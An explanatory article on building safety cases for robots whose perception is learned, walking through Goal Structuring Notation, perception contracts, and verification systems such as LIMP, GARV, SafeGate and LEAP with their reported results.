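# Auditing robot control software and arguing the safety of learned perception

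## What a safety case asks of a robot, and why learned perception resists review

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, and developers of autonomous robots have begun to do the same. A robot's safety case has to cover its control software, which turns sensor data and instructions into motion. The difficulty depends largely on what share of that software was trained rather than written by engineers.

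Some robots turn an instruction into an explicit plan or program and carry it out with a fixed policy, meaning rules or code that choose the robot's actions, do not come from training, and do not change while the robot runs. A person or a program can review such a robot step by step, checking each link from instruction to motion against a written requirement. The rules act on statements such as "there is a person two metres ahead". In many current robots, those statements come from a learned perception component, a neural network trained to identify objects and their positions from camera images and other sensor data. Nobody can review the network step by step in the same way. A developer may therefore be able to show that every step of a plan is right given the network's output, but have little evidence about whether that output matches the scene.

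### Claims, argument and evidence

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil followed after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Regulations made in 1992 required operators to submit a safety case for each installation, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation without a case accepted by the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports evidence of a substantial fall in risk, but acknowledges that the industry's own measures after the fire also contributed.

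A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had declared it safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers who wrote the case had not properly closed off or mitigated 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, and that the engineers and crews at the aircraft's base had no part in writing it. He calls the result "paper safety".

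Many safety cases take the form of a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Suppose a small robot carries parcels around an office, an example that comes from Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. An invented case for it, far too short for real use, could run like this:

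- Goal G1: The robot does not drive into a person while it delivers parcels on the third floor.
  - Context C1: The third floor has carpet, solid walls and indoor lighting. The robot's top speed is 1 m/s.
  - Assumption A1: Nobody walks towards the robot while it brakes.
  - Strategy S1: Argue over the stopping rule, the brakes and the distance estimate.
    - Goal G2: The software commands a stop whenever the estimated distance to a person is below 1.0 m. Solution Sn1: review of the code.
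    - Goal G3: From 1 m/s the robot stops within 0.4 m. Solution Sn2: brake tests on the carpet.
    - Goal G4: The estimated distance never exceeds the true distance by more than 0.5 m. Solution Sn3: tests with people in the corridor.

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, gives each element a shape and a meaning. A goal, in a rectangle, is a claim. A strategy, in a parallelogram, describes how the lower goals support the one above. A solution, in a circle, points to an item of evidence. Context fixes the conditions under which to read a claim, and an assumption, in an oval marked "A", is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Arrows with solid heads show support, and those with hollow heads show context.

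The distances in the example leave the robot enough room to stop. Suppose the software compares the estimated distance with its limit 20 times a second. By G4, the estimate must be below 1.0 m once a person is less than 0.5 m away, so by G2 the software commands a stop. The robot may travel another 0.05 m before the next comparison, which leaves 0.45 m. By G3 it needs 0.4 m to stop, so it halts 5 cm short of the person.

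A reviewer would still reject the case, because A1 is a terrible assumption for an office. Braking evenly from 1 m/s over 0.4 m takes 0.8 seconds, and in that time someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 1.1 m. The diagram makes this weak point easy to find, which is the notation's main benefit. The GSN standard cautions that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true. Haddon-Cave, who has seen GSN drawings that were yards long, is harsher and warns of "a false comfort in complexity".

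### The operating domain

Context C1 is a crude statement of the operating domain, the conditions (places, light, weather, objects) for which the developer claims safety. Hawkins and colleagues split the top of their model argument into two branches. In one, they argue that the system is safe inside the domain, and in the other, that it stays safe if it strays outside or a human takes over.

It is hard to decide how much detail a description of the operating domain needs. Hawkins and colleagues point out that listing "walls" and "doors" is not enough for the office robot, since some are see-through and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may not detect them. The description must also include the material. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, "people" is too coarse, and the domain should list children and adults separately. But every added distinction multiplies the combinations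 that someone has to analyse, and eventually the analysis becomes intractable. Hawkins and colleagues consider an exhaustive list of scenarios impossible in an open setting such as a city street. Some situations will fall inside the domain without anyone having thought of them, and the developer will have neither a hazard analysis nor a safeguard for those.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim also specify, among other things, the exact versions of the system and its models, the tasks, and the criteria for acceptable risk. The version of a trained network matters because retraining can change its output even on images where the developer intended no change. Applying evidence about an earlier version to a retrained one therefore requires a separate argument.

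### The control loop in symbols

The three lower goals of the office example concern different parts of the robot, and a little notation makes the division exact. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the loop that a camera-guided robot runs many times a second as four equations:

- Sensing: o = g(s, e)
- Perception: ŝ = h(o)
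- Policy: u = π(ŝ)
- Dynamics: next state = f(s, u)

The true state s is the actual situation, for instance a person standing 0.8 m away. The variable e is everything else in the environment that affects the image, such as glare, dirt on the lens or the colour of a coat. Together they produce the observation o, typically a grid of pixel values. The function h turns the pixels into the state estimate ŝ, which is the robot's estimate of the scene and its own position. The policy π picks the action u from ŝ alone, without access to s. The robot then moves according to the laws of physics, and the loop repeats.

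When π is a fixed policy, a reviewer can read its code and check a line such as "stop if ŝ is below 1.0 m" against G2. For larger programs, *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a chain of tools that works on models of robot software. Each claim in the safety case refers to a structured requirement. A program generates a formal assertion from the requirement, a verification tool checks the assertion, and the result goes back into the safety case. Engineers still write the structured requirements by hand, which takes most of the human effort. They usually apply such verification to a few tens of safety-critical requirements, so the work is manageable.

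The dynamics f are open to review as well. Engineers can write down a braking model and measure whether the robot obeys it. That leaves g and h, which Peper and colleagues treat as black boxes, and the environment behind e, whose distribution they treat as unknown. G4 is a claim about exactly these parts. (In their own test case, a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, π is also a trained network. They call it "known" in the sense that one can run it on any input, which is weaker than being able to read it as rules.)

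### When perception and policy are one network

A vision-language-action model has no boundary between h and π. A single trained network takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motion, so the loop contains u = F(o, instruction) and no ŝ. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, credits the turning point to a robot model called RT-2, which treats robot actions as tokens, the units of text that a language model generates. The network may well compute something like the distance to the nearest person internally, but the design provides no place to read that number and compare it with the measured distance. Of the three lower goals for the office robot, only the one about brakes would still make sense.

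Developers can still write a safety case for such a system by making claims about the behaviour of the whole. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) does this for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives a simulated car. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe in one particular simulator, with a camera as the sensor and traffic that behaves randomly. To support this goal, the paper argues that the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones in nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. Another goal is that SimLingo processes information from the camera properly, but the paper leaves inconsistencies in perception to future work.

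Some of these models also write out their reasoning before they act, but using that text in place of the missing ŝ is risky. As *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) explains, the image may influence the action along a route that bypasses the text. An experimenter can test for this by replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning and checking whether the planned path turns right. If the path stays in the lane, the text did not determine it.

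*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) considers a verifiable safety mechanism a precondition for using these models in the real world. One option it lists is to bound their actions with explicit external rules, which restores something like a fixed policy. But a rule about keeping 1 m away from people again requires an h to estimate where they are.

The learned component's output determines what a reviewer can examine separately. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a Brown University dissertation, lists the possible outputs as motor commands, a choice among ready-made skills, program code, and formal requirements for a planner. Motor commands give a reviewer the least to examine. But even a formal requirement can be logically flawless and still refer to the wrong object.

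### Why the perception network resists step-by-step review

Step-by-step review starts from a written requirement, which is hard to write for h. "Output a person whenever a person is in view" is clear in English, but h takes an array of numbers as input, and nobody can define a pedestrian in pixel values. A pedestrian may be crouching, half hidden by a van, or wearing a costume. Anyone who could state the rule in pixel values could program it directly, without training a network. Peper and colleagues list two versions of this problem among the main obstacles to verifying such systems: modelling images in a verifiable way and writing logical specifications for the networks. In practice, developers fall back on labelled images. People mark where the pedestrians are, and developers require h to agree with the marks. This is workable, but it replaces a definition with a collection of examples,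 and someone then has to argue that the examples are the right ones.

Even if the requirement were settled, a reviewer would want to know which part of the component fulfils it. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to trace every safety requirement down through the levels of the design to the components that implement it. In a hand-written component, the trace can continue to a particular function or line. It can't continue inside a network, because the network's behaviour comes from a very large number of weights, the values that training adjusts, and no document links any group of weights to the requirement about crouching pedestrians. The York group has separate guidance for machine-learned components, called AMLAS. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods will cope with large general-purpose networks, because engineers have long argued over whether these methods are practical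 for more modest software.

The safety argument therefore relies mainly on tests, which cover very little of the input space. The relevant inputs are the images that the operating domain can produce, and nobody can list them all, though they are far fewer than all possible images. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes 921,600 bytes, so the number of different images of that size has about 2.2 million digits, but nearly all of them are noise that no camera will ever record.

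Testers can sample the network's possible inputs instead of checking them all. To support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the network misses fewer than one person in 10,000 encounters, a developer needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Those encounters must also be typical of the place where the robot will work. Peper and colleagues note that vision components are known to be fragile when conditions shift. A new building with different lighting may be enough to invalidate the estimate.

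For industrial robots, the problem is especially serious when perception feeds a safety function, meaning one whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. This is because standards grade safety functions by performance level, a measure of how reliably they must work.

### Checking against a specification, and checking the specification against the world

A specification is a precise statement, in logic or code, of what the robot must and must not do. Verification means checking a plan or program against a specification. Checking that the specification and its assumptions fit the world is a separate job, called validation, and successful verification does not reduce the work it requires. Quartey points out that a plan can satisfy a specification that misstates what the user asked for. If someone asks for the red book on the table and there are several red books in the room, the robot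 may fetch the wrong one using a plan that passes every check. A similar mismatch can occur during execution if the planner's model assumes that closing the gripper leads to holding the book, but the book has slipped. Quartey argues that proof works within the model, and that experiments are needed to find out how well the model matches the environment.

The arithmetic for the office robot was verification. It showed that the robot stops in time if G2, G3, G4 and A1 hold. Tests in the corridor can't refute that inference, but they can refute A1 or G4. If h misses the person, the stopping rule has no distance to compare with 1.0 m, and the robot drives on without violating G2.

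G4 has the form of what researchers call a perception contract, a bound on perception error tight enough that one can prove the rest of the loop safe. Peper and colleagues object that existing work gives no guarantee once the visual conditions differ from those behind the bound. From recorded runs, they build a model of the whole loop that allows a range of probabilities for each perception error, and they compute the highest chance β of unsafe behaviour anywhere in that range. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that it falls within the range. This lets them conclude, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system behaves safely with probability at least 1 − β. If a developer has a very low β but a high γ, the proof is still correct but gives almost no assurance about the building in question.

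### An audit record for one screw

Researchers at Bosch have published a small example of what a reviewer might get to read. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, walk through a robot that fastens a screw on an assembly line. It is an illustration, and they report no experiment. A vision-language model, which is a network that works on images and text together, identifies the objects in the camera image. Design files supply what the factory already knows about the part. Every fact goes into a database with its source and a confidence value:

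| Fact | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| screw_12 is a screw | vision model | 0.93 |
| screw_12 has thread size M3 | vision model | 0.70 |
| screw_12 is 10 mm long | vision model | 0.65 |
| tool_1 is a screwdriver | vision model | 0.91 |
| tool_1 is a Phillips driver | vision model | 0.82 |
| hole_A is a threaded hole | vision model | 0.88 |
| hole_A has thread size M3 | design file | 1.00 |
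| hole_A is in aluminium alloy 6061 | design data | 1.00 |

A planner with explicit rules then queries the database. It confirms that screw_12 fits hole_A because both are M3, and it looks up the maximum torque, 0.6 newton metres, in a table indexed by thread size and material. The plan has five steps (pick, align, insert, tighten, verify the torque), and the planner checks each against its constraints before the robot moves.

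This is much easier to audit than a network that goes straight from image to motion. An auditor can trace where the 0.6 came from. They can also catch a gap that would count as a finding in a real audit: the planner concludes that screw_12 needs a Phillips driver, under a rule that applies to M3 screws with Phillips heads, but none of the listed facts gives the screw's head type.

The record shows where a fact came from but does not establish that it is true. A confidence of 1.00 means that the system accepts the design file without question, and the design file describes the part as drawn. If the supplier had cut the hole to M4, the entry would still read M3 at 1.00. The entry also applies only if the object in front of the screwdriver is hole_A, and that depends on the vision model, which identified something in the image as a threaded hole with a confidence of 0.88.

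The lower values need care too. Wickramarachchi and colleagues keep them so that the planner can hold back doubtful facts, but they give no threshold, and in the example a thread size scored at 0.70 is accepted. Multiplying 0.93, 0.70 and 0.88 gives 0.57 as the chance that the vision model is right about the screw, its thread and the hole. This calculation is valid only if the scores match real error rates and the errors are independent. Independence is doubtful when one model produced all three scores from the same cameras. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence this way without considering common causes.

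One safeguard in the example works without the camera. While the robot tightens the screw, a run-time monitor tracks how much the torque rises with each degree of turn and aborts if it rises too fast, which is a sign of crossed threads. This could catch a screw that the vision model had wrongly labelled M3, but only once the screw was in the hole.

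## LIMP: instructions translated into temporal logic before the robot plans

The Bosch robot has a known task, fastening a screw. When a robot takes instructions in ordinary English, a reviewer also has to check whether it turns each instruction into the right goal. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) presents LIMP (Language Instruction grounding for Motion Planning), a system that makes this step explicit. A large language model translates the instruction into a logical formula, vision models find the things it mentions, and a planner with fixed rules works out the route and the actions. LIMP is the first of three systems in Quartey's dissertation, which is more careful than the original paper about what the method guarantees.

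### Temporal logic and a two-stop errand

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about order in time to the ordinary "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). Four are enough here:

- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds at every step from now on.
- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before that.

Quartey uses the formula F(k ∧ F f), where k means the robot is in the kitchen and f means it is at the fridge. The formula requires the robot to be in the kitchen at some point and at the fridge at that time or later.

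A program can convert the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress. This one has three states. It starts in state 2, waiting for the kitchen. When the robot reaches the kitchen, the automaton moves to state 1 and waits for the fridge. A fridge visit then takes it to state 0, the accepting state, and the errand is done. If the robot can be at both places at once, the automaton jumps from 2 to 0. Any other event leaves it where it is. Suppose that the fridge is outside the kitchen, and run three plans through it:

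| Plan | State after each stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| hall, kitchen, hall, fridge | 2, 1, 1, 0 | accepted |
| fridge, hall, kitchen | 2, 2, 1 | not accepted: still waiting for the fridge |
| fridge, kitchen, fridge | 2, 1, 0 | accepted |

The third result may be surprising because someone who says "kitchen, then fridge" may want the robot to stay away from the fridge until it has been to the kitchen, which the formula doesn't require. Adding the condition (¬f) U k would rule out the third plan at its first stop. Both versions are reasonable readings of the English, and choosing between them requires knowing what the speaker meant.

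LIMP's planner accepts only "co-safe" formulas, which a finite run can satisfy regardless of what happens afterwards. It can't accept G ¬b, "never enter b", because a robot that has stayed out of b so far could still enter it later. The nearest substitute is (¬b) U (g ∧ ¬b), which keeps the robot out of b until it reaches g. This matters for a safety case because many safety requirements begin with "never", and LIMP can impose them only for the duration of a task.

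LTL also expresses order but not duration. Signal temporal logic, a related language, can express limits in seconds. In *From Language to Logic*, Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026) use it in a theoretical design for rules such as leaving grass within 5 seconds of entering it. They assume that the translation into logic is correct. LIMP automates that translation, so its correctness has to be justified.

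### From the sentence to the formula

The main example in the LIMP paper is the instruction "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it", with the warning "watch out for the robot in front of the toy". Before the instruction arrives, the robot has already moved through the space with a depth camera and built a 3D map that contains geometry but no labels.

LIMP calls the language model twice. The first call gives a rough formula about objects, F(green_plush_toy ∧ F(whiteboard ∧ ¬robot)). To guide it, LIMP puts translated examples into the prompt, choosing those whose wording is closest to the instruction. The second call rewrites the formula in terms of three things that the robot can do: be near something, pick it up, or release it. The result is F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E))), where:

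- A: the robot is near the green plush toy
- B: it has picked up the toy
- C: it is near the whiteboard in front of the toy
- D: it is near the other robot, the one in front of the toy
- E: it has released the toy at that whiteboard

A reviewer can compare this formula with the instruction and find a mismatch. The ¬D is joined to C, so it applies only at the moment the robot arrives at the whiteboard. A robot that brushes past the other robot on the way there still satisfies the formula. "Watch out" surely covers the whole trip, and expressing that requires replacing the innermost F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E) with an "until" formula, (¬D) U (C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E).

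Few users can read LTL, so LIMP shows them a dialogue instead. It lists the objects it has extracted and describes each subgoal in English, and the user confirms or types a correction. After a correction, the language model tries again. LIMP generates the English from the automaton by fixed rules, without the language model, so the English describes the formula that the planner will use. The dialogue is a weak defence against the slip above, though, because "near the whiteboard and not near the robot" sounds like what the user asked for.

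### From the formula to places

LIMP next looks for the toy, the whiteboard and the other robot in the pictures from its tour. A trained detector, OWL-ViT, draws boxes around anything that matches the text, and a second trained model, SAM, traces the outlines. LIMP then uses the depth readings to place these outlines in the 3D map.

LIMP uses fixed code to pick out the right whiteboard. It has eight spatial relations, such as "above", "between" and "in front of", and treats each object as a single point at the centre of its outline. A whiteboard counts as in front of a toy if its x-coordinate is smaller than the toy's by more than a set threshold.

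Because this code is explicit, a reviewer can predict some of its mistakes. The code judges "in front" from the origin of the map, so a user on the far side of the toy may have a different whiteboard in mind. It also accepts a whiteboard in front of any detected green plush toy, so one false detection can make the wrong whiteboard qualify.

Users cannot review the detector in this way. Quartey and colleagues identify its misclassifications as the main source of error at this stage. LIMP's 3D view shows users where it has placed each object, but the correction dialogue lets them change only the formula.

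### From the automaton to a path

The planner converts the formula into an automaton and chooses a sequence of states that ends in an accepting state. For each leg of travel, it labels the points within a set distance of the relevant objects. A point gets 1 if standing there would advance the automaton as planned, −1 if it would send the automaton into an unwanted state, and 0 if it would have no effect. The planner then flattens the map to two dimensions, treats the −1 regions as obstacles and searches for a path, backtracking if it finds none.

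Read literally, this rule would give a spot next to the other robot a 0, because passing it leaves the automaton waiting for the whiteboard. LIMP respects avoidance constraints much more often than its competitors, so the code may be stricter than the formula, but a reviewer would have to inspect the code before relying on that.

Quartey and colleagues call the resulting plans "correct-by-construction" because the planner builds them by following the automaton, so they need no separate check afterwards. According to the dissertation, a plan is correct relative to its specification, its grounding and its model of the robot's actions. Grounding links a word or symbol in the plan to a particular thing or place that the sensors have detected. The action model is also optimistic. When the planner adds "pick up the toy" to a plan, it advances the automaton immediately, as though the toy were certain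 to end up in the gripper.

In a safety case, LIMP's guarantee could support a goal such as "the plan satisfies this formula on this map". The developer would need other evidence that the formula matches the request, that the map matches the building, and that the robot can carry out its skills. The guarantee covers only the planned path, whereas LEAP, the next system, applies machine-checked proof to motions.

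### How often the plans were right

Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real-world environments. They compared it with NLMap-SayCan, in which a language model writes a list of steps, and Code-as-Policies, in which a language model writes a program. Both used the same language model as LIMP and had access to LIMP's spatial descriptions, grounding code and path planner, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the temporal logic. A plan counted as successful if it satisfied all the constraints in the instruction.

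| Type of instruction | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code-as-Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed object descriptions | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex or indirect language | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple, structured phrasing | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex order in time | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Order in time and spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

Over the whole set, this comes to about 118 successful plans for LIMP, 95 for NLMap-SayCan and 82 for Code-as-Policies. LIMP's lead comes almost entirely from the last two rows. It loses on indirect requests, such as putting some fruit that the speaker would like on the sofa, where the robot has to guess which object would satisfy the request. These success rates cover only planning, and a good plan may still fail when the robot carries it out.

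The temporal set includes a few impossible requests, such as "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter". An automaton makes the contradiction detectable because no sequence of events leads to acceptance. A plain list of steps has no comparable check and could send the robot to the counter.

### Telling translation errors from grounding errors

A plan can fail because the formula is wrong or because a correct formula is attached to the wrong object. The evaluation only partly separates these two causes. LIMP put the subgoals in the intended order for about 130 of the 150 instructions, so about 20 failed in translation because of ordering errors. At least 12 more failed for another reason, such as a wrong object or a missed avoidance constraint.

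Quartey and colleagues also report word error rates, which compare the text of the formula with a reference answer. LIMP scores 0.07 on the objects named, 0.03 on their spatial descriptions and 0.04 on the things to avoid. The last figure rises to 0.11 if the examples in the prompt are chosen at random instead of for their similarity to the instruction. These rates all measure translation, and none of the reported measures isolates how often the vision models placed an object wrongly, the number a safety case would need most.

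The results in the table are for first attempts, without help from a person. A graph in the paper shows success over rounds of correction, and Quartey and colleagues conclude that the dialogue raises success "with minimal chat turns". The dialogue can correct only the translation, which is also the part a better language model would improve. Newer models would probably do better than the one used in the experiments, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

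An intermediate kind of error occurs when a formula has the right structure but its symbols don't match the robot's software. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping". A translator may correctly structure this as F(p1 ∧ F p2), but the software has no p1. It has actions called "search" and "deliver", an object called "backpack" and a place called "loading_dock". GinSign trains a small language model to choose the action first, then an object or place of a type that the action allows. The final formula was logically equivalent to the correct one in 95.5% of cases, 1.4 times the previous best score. English and colleagues also call this grounding, but it links phrases to a list of symbols, and the robot still has to find the actual backpack with its camera.

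### When the robot's own action makes the map wrong

LIMP assumes that nothing changes between mapping and execution, but Quartey points out that the robot breaks this assumption whenever it moves something. In his example, the robot follows its first instruction by moving a blue ball from under a table in a garden to beside a conifer. The second instruction is to fetch the ball from beside the conifer and put it on the table. If the robot plans with its original map, it will look under the table, even though it interpreted both instructions correctly.

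A system called REALM fixes this by updating the map after each plan. It represents the garden as about 6.1 million small coloured blobs, called Gaussians, and records which of them make up the ball. An early selection rule assigned 724 Gaussians to the ball, including parts of the table and the ground that would have moved with it. The final rule assigns 254. After the first plan, REALM moves those 254 to the planned position, uses images to fill in the ground that the ball had hidden, runs a set of checks and adopts the result as the map for the next instruction. In the test, the system then located the ball 1.9 cm from its predicted position and 3.7 m from where it had started.

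The 1.9 cm figure shows only that REALM keeps its records consistent, because the robot's movements were simulated and an image-generation model produced the "after" pictures by drawing the ball where the prediction had put it. If a real gripper had dropped the ball halfway, this version of the map would still have shown it beside the conifer. Quartey acknowledges that on a physical robot new observations would have to correct the prediction, and REALM can use real camera images instead of the generated ones.

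The third system in the dissertation, PACTS, addresses the assumption that every skill works. It trains each skill to output both movements and predictions of facts such as "the door is open". In one simulated run, an adversary closes a door that the robot has just opened. The predictions change, and the planner has the robot open the door again. This helps the robot recover, but the same trained network produces both the predictions and the movements. Across four versions of PACTS on two simulated manipulation tasks, the predictions were between 82% and 91% accurate.

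### Checking decisions and plans from another source

LIMP constructs its plan from a formula. One can also take an existing program and have a model checker explore every state it can reach, looking for a violation. In the 2010s Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues did this for autonomous vehicles, aircraft and satellites. An agent program, made of explicit rules about beliefs, goals and intentions, took the high-level decisions. A typical property would be that if the agent believes there is an obstacle ahead, it chooses to avoid it. The checker worked through the beliefs that perception might deliver and confirmed that the agent chose properly in each case. Whether the beliefs were true was outside the proof, which in effect assumed correct perception. An agent that drove into an obstacle it had never detected would have behaved exactly as proved. (Probabilistic model checking,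 used in the TaxiNet case, can replace this assumption with error rates.)

Newer checkers work on plans that language models write. In *GARV*, Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out that a checker can miss a violation if it examines only the actions listed in a plan. Suppose the rule is never to enter a construction area, and the plan consists of one action, "go to the hall". The checker accepts the plan because it doesn't mention the construction area, but the shortest route to the hall may run through that area.

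GARV closes the gap with an action contract, which describes every route the navigation software might take for a given action. It then searches all reachable combinations of the robot's location, the state of the rule's automaton and the action in progress. If no combination breaks the rule, GARV issues a certificate that covers every permitted route. Otherwise it returns a route that breaks the rule. If the developer can force the robot to follow a chosen route, GARV also looks for the most efficient safe one.

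In 28 constructed cases, GARV exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the expected verdict on the 16 controls. Das and colleagues also ran 14 cases with two existing systems: SPINE, a planner based on a language model, and RoboGuard, which checks plans against safety rules for the scene. In two cases, RoboGuard accepted a plan with a route through the construction area. In five others, it gave no verdict because it could not process the format of SPINE's "inspect" actions, and counting those five as passes would seriously weaken a safety case.

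The evidence for GARV's route repair is thinner. On 30 artificial maps, each tested with three limits on route length, GARV found a safe route in 72 of 90 trials. A much simpler method, deleting the forbidden region from the map and searching again, did equally well in all 90. GARV's advantage lies in rules that depend on history, such as allowing entry only after a checkpoint, and in covering routes that the robot might take but didn't. In one test, two routes are equally short and the software happens to select the safe one. GARV rightly withholds the certificate. (The paper is inconsistent here: two passages describe the route-set and repair modes as not yet evaluated, while others report these results.)

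All of this depends on the map of regions. Das and colleagues did not model errors in perception or localisation, and they did not test on a physical robot. If builders fence off a corridor and nobody updates the map, the certificate for a route through it remains formally valid.

GARV assumes that the instruction itself is acceptable. SafeGate, introduced in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), checks the command before it reaches the planner. A language model receives the command, a scene description, a user profile and a list of what the robot can do. It looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards at the level of the task, the surroundings and the user. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a human-written template. Fixed rules reject a command if it has a severe hazard that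 nothing can prevent, defer to a person if a hazard has no template or a critical fact is missing, and authorise everything else.

For an authorised command, the templates also supply a contract with conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot. SafeGate checks the plan against this contract before execution and monitors compliance at run time.

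Obi and colleagues compared the gate with other systems on 230 commands. Besides RoboGuard, they included SELP, a planner that turns constraints into temporal logic, and GPT-4o on its own:

| System | Safe commands authorised (of 83) | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 |

The zero is encouraging, but 100 commands is a small sample. Even if the commands were typical of real use, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, where the right response is to ask. It deferred on 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. In a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. That test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have scored the same as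 SafeGate. Obi and colleagues give only qualitative results for the physical robot.

An auditor can trace every decision of the gate to the rule that produced it. But the rules apply only to the hazards and unknowns that the language model has listed, and the gate authorises by default. If the scene description leaves out a child on the kitchen floor and the model doesn't flag the omission, no rule about the child applies, and the robot may set off with the hot coffee.

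## LEAP: motions checked in Lean against what perception reports

When LIMP adds "pick up the toy" to a plan, it assumes the toy will end up in the gripper. GARV's certificates cover the robot's route but also leave out the grasp. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, checks the arm's motion itself, including whether the grip can carry the weight.

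LEAP stands for Lean-as-Policy. Given an instruction such as "Pick up the mug", a language model writes the conditions that any acceptable motion must meet in the formal language Lean, but it never outputs joint angles. A solver searches for a motion that meets the conditions, a verifier checks the motion against the same conditions, and the robot runs it only if the verifier accepts it.

A robot can pick up a mug by the rim or the handle, at many points on each and along many paths. A vision-language-action model or a Code-as-Policies program produces just one motion, and it is tested only when the robot tries it. Specifying the whole set of valid motions first would let a machine check any candidate against it, including one from a human operator or another network. Preferences such as speed go into a separate objective that ranks the motions in the set.

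### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Users write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura argues that such a kernel can be written in a few thousand lines of code, so people can audit all of it and don't need to trust the AI that found the proof.

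The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. In that version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would notice the error. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous because it can be proved without anyone noticing the error.

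Writing a result in Lean makes its hidden conditions explicit. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Forgione (2026) formalised a classic control engineering lemma about inverting a noise filter and found that it holds with probability one, although its wording may suggest that it holds in every case.

Lean had some use in robotics before LEAP. Galois' *Real-time Robotics Control in the Lean Language* describes how engineers translated a balancing robot's controller, which updates every 5 milliseconds, from C into Lean. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), language models wrote general plans and Lean proofs that the plans were complete, and succeeded in 12 of 13 standard planning domains. LEAP's Lean code describes which motions are valid, and a solver chooses among them.

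Fan and colleagues chose Lean because the same definition can serve as the specification, compile into a fast checker and be the subject of a theorem about what a passing check means. Lean's type system also rejects conditions that mix units, such as comparing newtons with kilograms. The main drawback is that a task can use only the physical laws in LEAP's library, and adding a law requires rebuilding the checker.

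The kernel itself has had bugs. In July, Lean 4.32.2 (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program prove any theorem, and in September, Lean 4.34.0 (2026) fixed three soundness issues found by AI adversarial testing. LEAP runs on version 4.19.0, which is older than both. A language model is very unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident, so this is a small worry compared with a wrong belief about the scene.

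### The set of valid motions

Fan and colleagues write q for an action, typically a trajectory of the arm with gripper events, and θ for a scene, which assigns one value to every relevant quantity: the mug's position, its mass, the friction of the gripper pads. Each condition is a "row", a function that must not be negative: gᵢ(q, θ) ≥ 0. There are three kinds:

- Goal rows express the instruction, for example that the mug ends up lifted.
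- Physics rows express what contact and motion require, for example that the grip holds the load.
- Embodiment rows express the robot's limits, for example the range of each joint.

A real arm never follows a command exactly. LEAP therefore associates each command q with an execution set B_r(q), which contains all the motions the robot might actually perform, given a tolerance r. The feasible set for one scene is

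F(θ) = { q : gᵢ(q′, θ) ≥ 0 for every row i and every q′ in B_r(q) }.

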